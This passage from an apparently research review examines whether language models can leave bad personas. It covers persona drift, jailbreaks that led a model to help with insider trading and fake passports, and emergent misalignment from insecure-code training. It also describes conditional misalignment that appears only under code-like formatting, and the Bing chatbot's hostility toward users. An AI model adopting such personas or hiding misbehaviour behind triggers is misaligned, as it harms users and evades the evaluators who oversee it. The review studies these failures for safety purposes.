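Perhaps schemers are harder to write because what they say differs from what they want. Rarity in fiction is a less convincing explanation, since egoists were more common than paragons in the collection and still scored far lower. Comparing chat models with their base versions would help show whether the low scores reflect a lack of skill or reluctance, but Yi and colleagues tested only chat models.

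Whatever its cause, this result fits poorly with Nardo's elicitation claim, which holds that training a helpful and honest character supplies nearly everything a model needs to produce its opposite. Selfish and deceitful characters are close to that opposite, and these models portrayed them badly. However, the test measured how well models take on a villain's role in single scenes, so it doesn't show how easily they can leave one.

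### A villain who is asked to stop

Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *RoleFUZZER*, came closer to testing whether a model can leave a bad persona. They gave three models the role of a menacing game character and told them to stay in character but respect the player's safety signals, including a safeword. Simulated players stress-tested these rules in 240 eight-turn conversations per model. Qwen3-32B kept playing after a safety signal in 58% of conversations and Gemma 4 31B in 62%. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the opposite mistake and broke character in 73%.

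The same researchers tested benign roles. As a tutor who must never give a full solution, Qwen gave one in 83.6% of conversations. As a job interviewer, it broke the rule on structured assessment in 81.1%, for example by giving candidates answers it should have withheld. Qwen slipped from these roles into the Assistant's ordinary helpfulness, but as a villain it often kept going after the player had asked to stop. Taken alone, this difference looks like the asymmetry Nardo predicted.

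The two tests created different conflicts for the model, however. The tutor fails by giving a begging student the answer, as the Assistant normally would, whereas a player who uses the safeword is asking the model to pause a role that its system prompt still demands. Ghate and colleagues suggest that failures depend on which trained habit a rule conflicts with, and Haiku's behaviour supports this, since it readily dropped the villain under the same instructions. The researchers didn't give a friendly game character the same safeword, so Qwen may have stayed in role more because of its instructions than because the character was a villain.

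## Measurements of persona inside the model

A model's behaviour does not always show whether a persona has gone, as the case of Paul demonstrated. Researchers who have the model's weights can also look at its activations, which might differ between the Assistant and a character imitating it.

Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. It places each reply between the default Assistant and other characters, so researchers can follow a persona from turn to turn without judging the words.

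### Finding the Assistant's direction

At each layer, a token's activations are a list of several thousand numbers. We can treat the list as a point in a space, and the axis is a direction in that space.

To find it, Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, including editors, jesters, ghosts and hives. They gave each model five system prompts per role and 240 questions per prompt, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model decided how fully each of the 1,200 answers expressed the role. For the roles that worked, the researchers averaged the activations over the answers, and they did the same for answers that the model gave as itself. The axis is the difference between two averages:

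v = (mean activations as the default Assistant) − (mean activations across fully played roles)

A reply's position is how far its activations extend in the direction v. A higher position means a closer match to the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, using a method that had no information about which roles resembled the Assistant. They found a similar direction, with bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultant end. Resemblance to the Assistant therefore seems to be the main difference between characters in these models.

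Much of this structure exists before post-training. The main direction was nearly identical in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma. When the researchers steered two base models towards the Assistant and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to", the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings. Post-training may have built the Assistant largely out of helpful human characters already present in the base model.

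When the researchers pushed Llama and Gemma far from the Assistant along the axis, the models wrote mystical, theatrical prose, while Qwen often invented a human life for itself. This isn't a fair test of Nardo's elicitation claim, even though we might expect villains at the far end if training a good character also creates its evil opposite. The far end represents the average of all the roles, good and bad, rather than the Assistant with its traits reversed.

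The whole space of roles, of which the axis is one part, accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and grammar. None of the three models was a frontier model, and all answered without step-by-step reasoning.

### Fifteen turns on four subjects

To see how the position changes during a conversation, Lu and colleagues simulated users who wanted help with coding, help with writing, emotional support, or a philosophical discussion about AI. They invented five users for each subject and 20 topics for each user, which gave 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. The models had no system prompt. They ran everything with three models playing the user, in case one had an unusual style.

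In coding conversations, the models stayed close to the Assistant throughout. They mostly stayed close in writing conversations too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three models moved steadily away from the Assistant, whichever model played the user. Llama moved furthest in the philosophical conversations.

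This kind of drift can do harm. In a separate case study, a simulated user became convinced that they were awakening Qwen's consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen hedged at first, but by the end it was calling the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Its position stayed low while it encouraged the delusion.

The steady downward trend doesn't by itself show that the models were unable to return, because the users also kept talking about the same thing. A model that responded only to the latest message would drift in the same way if the messages became more emotional or more probing.

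### Whether the latest message decides the position

Lu and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with about 15,000 user messages per model. They converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used the embedding to predict the position of the reply and how far that position had moved since the previous reply.

The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position (measured by R²) but only about 10% of the variation in how much the position changed. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits were associated with positions near the Assistant. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests for a distinctive authorial voice were associated with positions further away.

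Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where it was before. If so, recovery should be easy. A model that had drifted during a long conversation about consciousness would move back as soon as the user asked for help with a spreadsheet.

The figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem because, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, user messages depend on the conversation so far. For example, a user complains that the model is "still hedging" only after it has hedged, so the embedding of that complaint contains information about the earlier turns as well as the new request.

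The low figure for changes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model's position depended only on how the conversation began, apart from small random movements, so that coding conversations stayed near 80 and therapy conversations near 20. The latest message would still predict the position very well, because it would show which kind of conversation this was. It would hardly predict the changes, because they would be random. The results would follow the same pattern even though the latest message had no influence.

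A better analysis would predict each position from both the latest message and the previous position. An even better test would switch the subject halfway through, from therapy to coding in some conversations and from coding to therapy in others. Lu and colleagues did neither, so their experiment gives a plausible reason to expect quick recovery but doesn't demonstrate it.

### A jailbroken model that partly came back

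One of their case studies comes closer to testing recovery. The user's first message told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen answered several requests for unethical information. Its position was far from the Assistant. It moved further away when the user asked about the broker's background, which Qwen had to invent, and moved back toward the Assistant when the user asked how a hobby trader should do research.

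After enough ordinary explanations, the position returned to the Assistant's usual range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the attempts. The jailbreak and the unethical answers were still in the context.

This suggests that an ordinary user might get the model to produce contrary evidence itself by asking a question that almost any character would answer as the Assistant would.

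This was only one conversation, however, and the recovery was incomplete. Qwen still helped with the passport in the other half of the attempts, even though its position looked normal. The passport question also differed from the earlier ones, so some of the refusals may have come from the request rather than from the return of the Assistant. Asking the same question before and after the ordinary explanations would have been more informative.

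### An angel and a demon at the same distance

To use the axis to study bad personas, we need to know how distance from the Assistant relates to harm. Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten innocuous questions. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful requests, such as a question about how to run a successful ransomware attack. The full set of combinations comes to 1.21 million conversations.

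The further the first reply was from the Assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. First replies near the Assistant very rarely led to harmful ones. But distance accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation, and the particular role also mattered a good deal. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave harmful replies more often.

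Leaving the Assistant persona therefore makes bad behaviour possible but not inevitable. The experiment also does not test the effect of drift, because the instruction to play the role was still in the context when the harmful request arrived. A model playing a demon may comply because of that instruction.

A rising position on the axis shows that the model is becoming more like the Assistant, but not whether it is leaving a good character or a bad one. Researchers could test whether bad characters are harder to leave by starting an angel and a demon at the same distance from the Assistant, asking both the same how-to questions, and comparing how quickly they return to it. Lu and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

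### Holding the activations in place

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep models near the Assistant by editing their activations, a method they call activation capping. At selected layers, software applies this rule to every token:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis (scaled to length one), ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Although it is called a cap, the rule sets a lower limit on the model's resemblance to the Assistant. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3v and raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

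The researchers set τ near the default Assistant's average position and tested the method on 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to be a harmful character. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked between 65% and 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same kinds of questions without a jailbreak. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't fall.

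Anthropic's summary of the research reports a reduction of roughly 50%. Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so this figure may be somewhat too high.

Capping their activations usually made Qwen and Llama behave better, even though the full jailbreak was still in the context. As with Kwon's refusal pattern, changing the activations could override text in the context.

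The capping results are better evidence about preventing a bad persona than about recovering from one. In the case studies, Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with the cap on from the start. The capped Qwen never encouraged the user's delusion, so it never had to recover from a context full of its own encouragement. To test recovery, researchers would need to let the model drift, keep its replies in the context, and then turn on the cap. They could also turn the cap off later to see whether the model stayed in the Assistant persona or went back to the other character.

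### When the position recovers and the behaviour doesn't

*ContextEcho* gives another reason to be careful with these measurements. After the tone of Qwen 3 32B had drifted over a long coding session, the researchers steered the model back along the axis that Lu and colleagues had published. As they increased the steering, the model's position returned smoothly towards the Assistant, but a judge model's rating of the replies fell by 0.24 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

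The experiment was small and tested only four steering strengths, including zero. The researchers steered a single layer, whereas capping worked only when Lu and colleagues applied it to several layers. Using a single layer can't be the whole explanation, because steering one layer towards the Assistant did reduce harmful replies to jailbreaks. The kind of drift may matter more. In the coding sessions, a drifted model might name Python as its favourite language instead of saying that it has no preferences, and a direction derived from roles such as bard and consultant may not capture that difference. Strong steering can also make text worse overall, and the researchers didn't check for this.

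A fixed direction may also change its meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 that separated true answers from false ones well on basic science questions, even when a prompt told the model to give the opposite of every right answer.

The researchers then had the model read a conversation in which an AI discussed its own consciousness. By the end, the direction still sorted the science questions correctly, but it had reversed for questions about the model's experience, placing the answers they counted as false on the true side. The same happened with a conversation in which an AI came to describe itself as a god. Steering along a direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

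Lampinen and colleagues didn't test the Assistant Axis, which may be more stable. But Lu and colleagues derived it from answers to single questions, then applied it to conversations of up to 15 turns, some of them about AI consciousness. If the model scores low on the axis late in such a conversation, it might have left the Assistant persona, or the low score might be partly because the axis no longer measures quite the same thing.

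The same study offers weak evidence that a model can return to an earlier persona. In one script, two language models argued about whether they were conscious, one for and one against. After a few turns, the representations began to swing back and forth as the speakers alternated. If taking one role had prevented a return to the other, the swings should have stopped. But the script called for both roles throughout, and neither speaker was a villain, so the result shows only that a model can switch quickly between two expected speakers.

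A conversation from another source had much the same effect as one the model had produced itself. This is reassuring for experiments in which researchers insert the model's earlier replies, at least for changes of this kind. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

### What keeps a persona in place

In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (September 2026) studied which character a model expresses when researchers push its activations towards one character while the text still calls for another. They used Llama-3.1-8B and two harmless characters: Nurse Reyes, a terse emergency-room veteran, and Priya, an anxious and apologetic novice programmer. The system prompt described the nurse, and the user asked why their sourdough starter had died.

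The researchers first pushed the activations at one layer towards Priya as the model wrote each token. When the push was strong, the activations had moved back by 98–100% of the push at the next token, and the model still wrote mostly as the nurse.

Sun and colleagues describe this as the model restoring its usual state. The effect probably follows from how the network is built, although it looks like an attractor. The activations at layer 28 for a new token depend on what the earlier layers computed for previous tokens, and a push at the output of layer 28 comes too late to affect that. The push can influence the next measurement only by changing which token the model picks. The next measurement is therefore close to its normal value, so the change from the pushed value is roughly the push in reverse. With a much weaker push, the ratio was 1.64 and the movement was less clearly opposite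 to the push, as we would expect if ordinary variation between tokens was larger than the push.

The written text seemed to hold the persona in place. When the model had access to only the last token it had written, the same kind of push brought out phrases typical of Priya, although the text became broken and repetitive. When the model had access to the full text, its writing stayed fluent and the nurse remained dominant. In a separate pilot with only one sample for each setting, a constant push of the right strength produced fluent text in the new character's voice, so the written text didn't always hold the persona in place.

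The other experiments changed the model's stored record of the text. As a model reads, each layer computes numbers called keys and values for every token and keeps them in a K/V cache, so that later tokens can draw on them without repeating the work. Sun and colleagues ran the model as Priya, saved the cache, and put parts of it into the nurse's conversation. They counted phrases typical of Priya and measured how repetitive the text was. They also measured whether the activations at layer 28 were closer to Priya's average or the nurse's, on a scale where +7.2 would match Priya exactly:

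| Layers with Priya's cache | Priya's phrases per 100 words | Different words as a share of all words | Internal shift towards Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.3 | 0.85 | −1.38 |
| 9–20 | 15.5 | 0.77 | +3.83 |
| 21–31 | 10.5 | 0.39 | +4.09 |
| All | 24.8 | 0.65 | +3.96 |

Replacing the middle layers worked best, producing Priya's manner without much repetition. Replacing the late layers moved the activations just as far but made the text very repetitive. As in *ContextEcho*, the model could behave quite differently even when its internal position was similar.

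Priya's cache also contained the words she had written, so those words might have caused the whole effect. In a control, both caches held the same generated words and differed only in the character described in the system prompt. Replacing the middle layers still shifted the activations by +3.60, almost as much as before. So the cache seems to carry a persona in how the model processed the words, as well as in the words themselves.

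Each row of the table comes from ten replies of at most 50 tokens, all to the same question about sourdough. In three longer replies, Priya's manner lasted for 150 tokens, but the software replaced the cache again at every token, so this doesn't show that the persona could last without those replacements. Many of the phrases the researchers counted were hesitations such as "um" and "oh no", so text that was merely incoherent could have scored as Priya. The researchers also tested the cache only in one direction, from the nurse to Priya, so the results don't show whether one character was harder to displace than the other.

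## Undoing a character that training has put in

A new chat doesn't remove a character that training has put into a model's weights. The evidence against that character has to come from further training.

Telling a model to drop a persona also works less well when the persona was trained in than when it came from a system prompt. *Open Character Training* (2025) tested models given the same personas by each method, telling them to break character. The prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while a classifier could still recognise the persona more reliably in the trained models' answers.

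Most research on undoing a bad character learned in training concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In one case from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

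This doesn't happen to every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the models had mastered the narrow task, so stopping earlier avoided it.

### Thousands of examples in, about a hundred out

Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. About 120 secure examples were enough to remove the misalignment, apart from one ambiguous answer. Training for the same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left only 0.5% of answers misaligned.

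Realigning the model took 120 examples, a fiftieth of the 6,000 used to misalign it. We would expect the opposite if the bad persona were harder to leave than to enter. But the ratio may exaggerate the difference, because 6,000 was the size of the dataset and fewer examples might have been enough to misalign the model. GPT-4o had also been trained extensively as the Assistant before the experiment, which gave the good character an advantage.

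In another experiment, they compared good and bad examples more evenly by keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples and varying the share of bad ones. With code, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the examples were insecure. With health advice, it appeared when only 25% were wrong, so a minority of bad examples outweighed the good ones.

That looks like the asymmetry Nardo described, but Bayesian updating also predicts it, because harmful advice is stronger evidence about a character than sound advice is. The difference between code and health suggests that the balance depends on the kind of example as well as on whether it is good or bad.

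On a wider set of tests, retraining made all the bad behaviours less common, but some were still above their original level after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training on health advice seems to have suppressed the general bad character without undoing the narrow habit that had produced it.

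In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) gave base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families some basic training in following instructions, then trained them to either misbehave or be safe. Models trained to misbehave returned to their starting behaviour after a few steps on good data, and models trained to be safe quickly lost their safety on harmful data. Training a model for longer in one direction didn't prevent the reversal.

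These reversals may not be as quick as they seem. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on good and bad financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to restore the model, and it then stayed well behaved even when they repeated the harmful training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the restored model again.

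This was one model of moderate size, and we don't know whether a similar difference helped GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues found reversals on several kinds of data, so length is unlikely to explain all of them. But the effect of length does make the number of examples in any one experiment a poor measure of how deeply a character is ingrained.

Continuing to train on good data can also make a model worse. In Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues' *Objective Matters* (2026), models trained on ordinary tasks such as maths problems tended to become easier to jailbreak and more likely to endorse narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic statements. These effects were small after a little training and grew with more. Two training methods avoided a significant rise in endorsement of these traits. One penalised the model for moving away from its original predictions, and the other included comparisons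 between safe and unsafe replies. So a developer who wants the Assistant back should choose both the training method and the examples carefully.

### What remains when the behaviour has gone

Huang and colleagues also derived an equation for how behaviour changes during training. One part of it is a rebound, a tendency to move back from wherever earlier training has taken the model. In its simplest form:

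rebound = p₋ × Σq₋² − p₊ × Σq₊²

Here p₊ and p₋ are the model's probabilities of producing a good or a bad reply. Each q is the probability of one possible next token within good replies or within bad ones, and Σq² measures how narrow the choice is. It equals 1 if the model always picks the same token and 0.1 if it is equally likely to pick any of ten. A positive rebound pushes the model towards good behaviour.

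Suppose a model gives bad replies 90% of the time, and its good replies are spread evenly over ten tokens. If its bad replies always use the same token, the rebound is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.89. If they are also spread evenly over ten tokens, the rebound is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.08. A narrow character should therefore be easier to undo than a varied one, and under the equation this applies equally to good and bad characters.

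In the researchers' tests, models that had learned safety from narrow, repetitive examples lost it faster than models that had learned it from varied ones, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety. Emergent misalignment also comes from narrow data, which may be part of the reason it reverses so easily. However, the researchers didn't test this by varying how narrow the harmful data was.

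The equation also led them to expect that training would leave a hidden trace even after it was reversed. To test this, they trained a model in one direction, reversed the training until its behaviour matched the starting point, and then repeated the original training. The model changed faster the second time, and the more of the original training it had received, the faster it changed.

A model whose behaviour has returned to normal, which is the usual definition of recovery, can therefore still be easier to corrupt than it was before. Huang and colleagues found the same effect with safe behaviour and with a tendency to write positive or negative film reviews, so it is not specific to bad characters.

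### Restoring the Assistant from inside

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what training had changed. This tool breaks a model's activations down into many features, each a direction that researchers can try to interpret from the texts that activate it. Several features became more active in the misaligned versions of GPT-4o. The most important one responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona, so the researchers called it the toxic persona feature. Strengthening it made the normal model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

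OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, looked at the features that had become less active. Many of these responded to answers, explanations and practical advice. The feature whose activity had fallen most was especially active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so it seems closely connected with the default persona. When the researchers restored its activity, misalignment fell below 1% in all the misaligned models, and the answers remained coherent.

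This may help explain why inserting that marker into a harmful reply restored refusals in *Any-Depth Alignment*. If the marker activates an Assistant feature, it could bring the character back as well as give the model a new start. Nobody has tested this connection directly, and the two studies used different models.

The opposite intervention, suppressing many of the strongest assistant features in the normal model, was much weaker and made it misaligned only to a limited extent. OpenAI concludes that these features protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona feature drives it. This agrees with the finding that an angel and a demon can be equally far from the Assistant, so moving away from the Assistant doesn't by itself make a model villainous. The evidence, though limited, suggests that a model can return to the Assistant persona more easily than it can leave it.

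Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found much the same pattern in four open-weight models. Harmful training strengthened features related to deception and sarcasm and weakened those related to the Assistant's identity. Steering a single feature could return a misaligned model almost to its original level of alignment. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with the harmful features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Nardo may therefore be right that the bad character comes from stories, even though the model can recover from it.

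Some directions work less well. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), harmful training raised the share of misaligned answers in Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7%. Steering the model towards honesty reduced this only to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another, although the model became more honest than it had been before the harmful training. Honesty is only one part of the Assistant's character, so restoring it may leave bad traits in place.

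Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, so the researchers have to keep applying it as the model writes, and the misalignment would presumably return if they stopped. These experiments show that a misaligned model can still behave like the Assistant, but not that the other character is permanently gone.

### A different character or a blurred one

There are two main explanations of what harmful training does to a model. It may select a different character from those the model already knows, as the persona selection model implies. Or it may damage the model's ability to keep characters apart. Costa and Vicente (2026) call this damage persona-model collapse in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, and they accept that both effects can occur in the same model.

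*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the selection account, arguing that harmful training draws on a small set of directions for personas the model already has. When the researchers removed these directions during training, the misalignment didn't come back even on a second pass through the data.

Costa and Vicente tested the collapse account by giving four models 100 roles each, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. In each role, the model rated its agreement with 30 statements about morality ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave a 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before it was trained on insecure code and in 73% afterwards, so the characters had become much cruder. Repeated answers in the same role also varied more in all four models.

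Much of this damage came from training on code of any kind. After training on secure code, GPT-4o chose the extremes 48% of the time. Across the four models, the measure of consistency fell by an average of 60% after secure code and 75% after insecure code. The harmful examples made things worse, but they caused less of the change than the before-and-after figures suggest.

The models' moral profiles are harder to explain by selection. When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play toxic characters, those characters gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, gave high ratings to nearly everything, so they don't seem to have adopted one of those toxic characters. In one Qwen model, activations also varied less between roles after the harmful training. This effect was small in most layers and clearest near the end of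 the network.

If training has selected another character, the Assistant is still available, and a small amount of evidence might bring it back. If training has blurred the characters, retraining has to restore the distinctions between them, which should take longer. In that case, the default Assistant might behave well again while the model still played other roles crudely.

The quick return after unrelated health advice fits selection better. So does the success of steering a single feature, because changing one feature seems unlikely to repair a general loss of ability.

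But there is also some evidence that repairing an ability can help. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes three kinds of harmful training that all made models worse at recognising their own writing. Training the models to recognise it again reduced their misalignment in each case. Training on another ability helped only in the two cases where the harmful training had reduced that ability. Three cases are too few to be sure that restoring lost ability caused the improvement.

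Costa and Vicente didn't retrain their misaligned models on good examples. If someone did, and then repeated the questionnaire, we could see whether the distinctions between roles return as quickly as the Assistant's good behaviour.

### Good behaviour with an exception

A training example of good behavior can teach a model that the Assistant behaves well in general, or only in situations like the one in the example. In the second case, the bad character may survive in situations that resemble the bad examples.

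Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for such exceptions. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and tried to prevent or reverse the effect with good conversations, either mixed in with the code or added afterwards. They then asked the same open-ended questions with and without a request to format the answer like code:

| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with the code-like format |
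|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, mixed with good conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, mixed with good conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, followed by 10,000 good conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |

The mixed training hid the bad character without removing it. Anyone who tested these models only with ordinary questions would have concluded they were safe.

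Retraining on good conversations after the harmful training worked far better. With the code-like format, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, which is about ten out of 2,400, and they came from two of the eight questions. That was about ten times the rate without the format, and the original model gave no misaligned answers. Retraining had therefore removed nearly all the misalignment, even under the conditions most likely to reveal it.

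Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn "conditional personas", which appear only with certain cues. This is the closest thing in these experiments to Nardo's idea that each surviving waluigi has its own triggering phrase.

Good examples can even help to create the exception. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this first with a harmless trait. They took lists of numbers written by a model told to answer in German, and attached the name Michael to every request for a list. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 ordinary lists for users with other names or no name, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

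Their explanation is that the name Michael and the task always occurred together in the original lists, so those lists didn't show which of the two went with German. The ordinary lists contained the same task without the name, and this contrast led the model to connect German with Michael.

The same thing happened with examples of a model cheating on tasks, each of which included an instruction that invited the cheating. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about the same as the untrained model. When the researchers added good answers under a normal instruction to the training data, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inviting instruction and stayed the same under the normal one.

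Clarke and colleagues mixed the good and bad examples together, so their result is a warning about diluting bad data rather than about retraining a model afterwards. The effect was strongest when the good examples closely resembled the bad ones except for the cue. Good data that covers many situations, including those where the bad examples occurred, should be less likely to leave an exception in which the model still behaves badly.

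The models learned when to speak German the same way they learned when to misbehave, so this kind of persistence doesn't require a bad character pretending to be good.

### Whether good training makes its opposite easier

Nardo's elicitation claim is about the reverse process, in which training a model to have a good character makes the opposite character easier to bring out. Lee and colleagues describe this as an empirical phenomenon, but few studies have compared the same model before and after such training.

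Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, made one of the most direct comparisons. They treat a model as a mixture of a good and a bad component, much as Nardo does. If the bad component starts with a small probability α, and each sentence of bad behaviour in the prompt adds β to its log odds on average, the number of sentences needed to reach even odds is about:

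log(1/α) / β

Good training should make α smaller, which makes the bad component harder to bring out. But it might also make β larger, so that each bad sentence has more effect. For the two behaviours that Wolf and colleagues tested in Llama 2 13B, β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the base model.

That supports part of Nardo's claim, but it doesn't show that the bad behaviour became easier to elicit overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that training raises β from 2 to 10 and log(1/α) from 2 to 30. Reaching even odds of bad behaviour then takes three bad sentences instead of one, even though each sentence is five times as powerful. In the actual tests, it took about three sentences with the chat model, while Wolf and colleagues note that it takes little to elicit bad behaviour from base models.

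β can also rise without the bad character becoming stronger. If training cuts the luigi's rudeness from 10% of its lines to 0.1% and leaves the waluigi unchanged, a rude line becomes 100 times stronger as evidence for the waluigi. Wolf and colleagues estimated β using a separately trained model as a stand-in for the bad component, and they only conjecture that training makes bad behaviour more accessible.

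Other comparisons give the claim less support. In a rough comparison from Qi and colleagues, the chat version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers less often after a harmful opening than the base version did without one. This suggests that safety training made harmful answers harder to get.

Wang and colleagues compared ordinary GPT-4o with a "helpful-only" version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If safety training made the opposite character easier to bring out, the ordinary version should have been easier to corrupt. Training on examples of bad advice misaligned both to a similar degree. When they instead rewarded two versions of the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, the helpful-only version became much more misaligned than the ordinary one. But these tests measure how easily further training changes a model, and prompts might work differently.

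How easily a model turns bad is also different from how well it plays a bad character. The chat models that Yi and colleagues tested played villains poorly, but they might still slip easily into crude insults or threats, which take little skill. To test both, researchers would need to give the base and chat versions of a model the same prompts, then measure how much prompting each needs to turn bad and how convincing the resulting character is.

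## Deployed chatbots and models left talking to themselves

Nardo's main evidence for one-way collapse came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney. Soon after Microsoft launched a preview of it in February 2023, some users posted conversations in which it became rude. Nardo wrote that nobody had seen it become polite again, and gave a conversation about cinema times as an example.

### An argument about the date

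The user in that conversation asked where *Avatar* was showing. The chatbot replied that the new film, *The Way of Water*, would not come out until December 2022. It correctly gave the day's date as 12 February 2023, then insisted that the year was 2022. *Bing* (Willison, 2023), a blog post about the chatbot's first week, reproduces much of the rest of the conversation.

The chatbot became hostile over several replies. It first apologised for the confusion but still got the year wrong. When the user said their phone showed 2023, it suggested that the phone might have a virus. After more corrections, it complained that the user was wasting its time. Many of its replies still ended with a smiley, and Willison found the tone aggressive but somehow friendly. This looks more like a gradual change than a hidden character revealing itself, although a gradual change could still end in a persona the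 model can't leave.

The user then tried to make peace by offering to explain their reasons, saying they had always meant well, and asking how they could help the chatbot believe them. In three replies in a row, the chatbot still said that the user had not been a good user and that it had been a good chatbot.

Nardo's argument predicts this result, but so does Bayesian updating, because the chatbot's own accusations outweigh a user's friendly remarks.

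The user also never changed the subject. In its last published reply, the chatbot gave the user three options: apologise, stop arguing and get help with something else, or start a new conversation. It displayed a button for the second option. The transcript ends there, so we don't know whether pressing the button would have brought back an ordinary search assistant.

A reporter had a similar experience, which O'Brien (2023) describes in *The Microsoft Bing AI chatbot is creating disturbing medium-as-social-actor presence experiences*, a repost of an Associated Press story. The chatbot became more hostile when the reporter asked it to explain itself, and eventually compared the reporter to Hitler. Asking a hostile character to justify itself encourages it to stay hostile, so this was also a weak test of recovery.

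### A rake and a declaration of love

Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours and asked about its "shadow self", and it declared that it was in love with him (Fortune, 2023). When he changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake, it gave him a detailed list of things to consider, then told him again that it wanted to love him, according to NPR.

An ordinary question therefore brought back ordinary behaviour, but only briefly. Nardo could say that a lovesick character can give shopping advice. On the Bayesian account, advice about rakes is very weak evidence compared with a long series of romantic messages, because almost any character might give it. Asking ten practical questions in a row would have been more informative, as in the conversation where a jailbroken Qwen model moved back towards the Assistant after several ordinary explanations.

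One reader who replied to Nardo thought the Bing examples were mixed. In the reader's experience, the chatbot sometimes went back to being a fairly normal assistant after a while, and the user then had to coax the other persona out again. The reader's example of normal behaviour was a reply in which the chatbot said it didn't know how to discuss the topic and recommended a Bing search.

That reply may not have come from the model. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that separate classifiers checked the text for harmful content. When they flagged something, the system could withhold the reply, divert the user to another topic or send them to ordinary search. A filter could therefore have produced some apparent recoveries. This doesn't fully explain why the user had to coax the other persona back, but the reader's account is too informal to settle this.

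### Which conversations people posted

Nardo took the examples from a collection called *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. Its compiler included only cases with screenshots, called them striking, and added new ones as they turned up. The collection can show that a chatbot sometimes behaves badly, but it is poor evidence of how often the bad behavior stops. A user whom the chatbot calls an enemy will probably post the insult, and may not post a polite answer that comes later.

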